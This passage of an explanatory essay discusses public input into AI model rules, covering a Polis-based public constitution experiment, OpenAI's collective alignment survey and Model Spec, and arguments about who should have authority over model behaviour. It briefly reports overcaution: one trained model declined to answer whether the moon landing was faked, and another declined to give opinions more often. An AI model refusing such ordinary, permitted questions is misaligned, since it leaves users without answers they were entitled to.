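Suppose group A contains 80% of participants. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, it has 84% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would narrowly miss it. This scoring method protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but a smaller minority could be absorbed into a larger group.

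The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as the constitution Anthropic had published for Claude. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and scored about the same on general knowledge and mathematics. Human raters saw little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave the reasons scientists accept that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

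On US opinion surveys, however, the public's model matched every political group less well, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a chatbot to be impartial instead of sharing their views, so a model can follow the public's principles more closely while resembling the public less.

The comparison shows that changing the constitution changed the model. The researchers did not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. As with truthfulness in PRISM, people can agree on a principle but mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite an international project in which participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean high-quality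 output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried to derive general rules from judgements of single responses. The study had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking.

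OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's interpretation of the Spec. Its rankings may have matched participants' partly for that reason, so the 80% may overstate support for the Spec itself.

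OpenAI then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to participants' choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a model to handle indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researcher-led method would be hard to use with many more people.

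Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the update covered guidelines on generating political content. Unlike Huang and colleagues, OpenAI did not report training a model to measure the effect of the public's input.

It is unclear how far either project has continued in 2026. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. It updated the Spec again on 18 August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* lists changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of models' abilities, but does not mention another round of public input.

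### Who should decide

Many people would object to giving every view a share in the result. If 10% of a population thinks a racial insult is harmless, it seems wrong to make a model 10% more tolerant of it. Coyne's distinction between surveying annotators and giving them authority helps answer this objection. A survey of what a community finds offensive should record that 10%, because leaving it out would falsify the estimate, but designers don't have to act on it. If annotators have authority, limits on that authority can rule out some outcomes in advance, as a constitution limits a legislature. Coyne accepts such limits and requires, for example, that a judgement about harm reflect a reasonable view of what harm is.

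Someone still has to set those limits. Huang and colleagues wrote their moderation rules before the vote and released the anonymised data, so outsiders can check what they did. They removed some statements, but the people who wrote them could still vote on everyone else's. Removing statements in this way seems easier to defend than removing annotators for holding unpopular opinions.

A representative sample of annotators can also be unreliable on questions that need expertise. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is independently right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. If each of 101 annotators has a 60% chance of being right about a drug dose, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because the question involves a common misconception,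 the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and a single competent pharmacist would be far better.

But a pharmacist has no special standing to decide how much risk an adult may take. Even when a question has a factual answer, people can disagree about how a model should respond. Coyne's example is who won the 2020 US presidential election, where Coyne thinks the public should help decide whether a model takes a stance or declines to answer. Experience can also be a kind of expertise. People who have had an eating disorder may notice a danger in the fasting answer that a doctor overlooks.

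A harder objection is that designers keep control by choosing the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts and decided which proposals to adopt. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 initial statements to start the voting, set the cut-off and reworded the winning statements for training. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. They cite a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so this may have excluded much of the public. The filter is reasonable if participants are there to give informed evidence, but it weakens any claim that they speak for everyone.

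Coyne replies that organisations can limit their own power. Governments set up agencies that make decisions independently, and a company could do the same with a panel of annotators. The two projects limited their own power to different degrees. Participants in the Polis vote could raise issues the researchers had not thought of, and a numerical rule selected the winning statements. In OpenAI's study, participants could write their own criteria for judging responses, but the company made every final decision. By Coyne's standards, OpenAI asked participants for evidence of their preferences but gave them no authority.

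OpenAI had reasons to keep the final decision. Participants judged one conversation at a time, which doesn't reveal whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate people at scale. Coyne also notes that designers who keep control remain clearly responsible for any harm. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", where a company presents its own choices as the public's and so appears less accountable for them.

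OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations and admits that it did not check its final proposals with participants. With fairly little effort, the company could find out whether it had understood the participants by showing them the proposed wording and examples of how that wording would change a model's answers.
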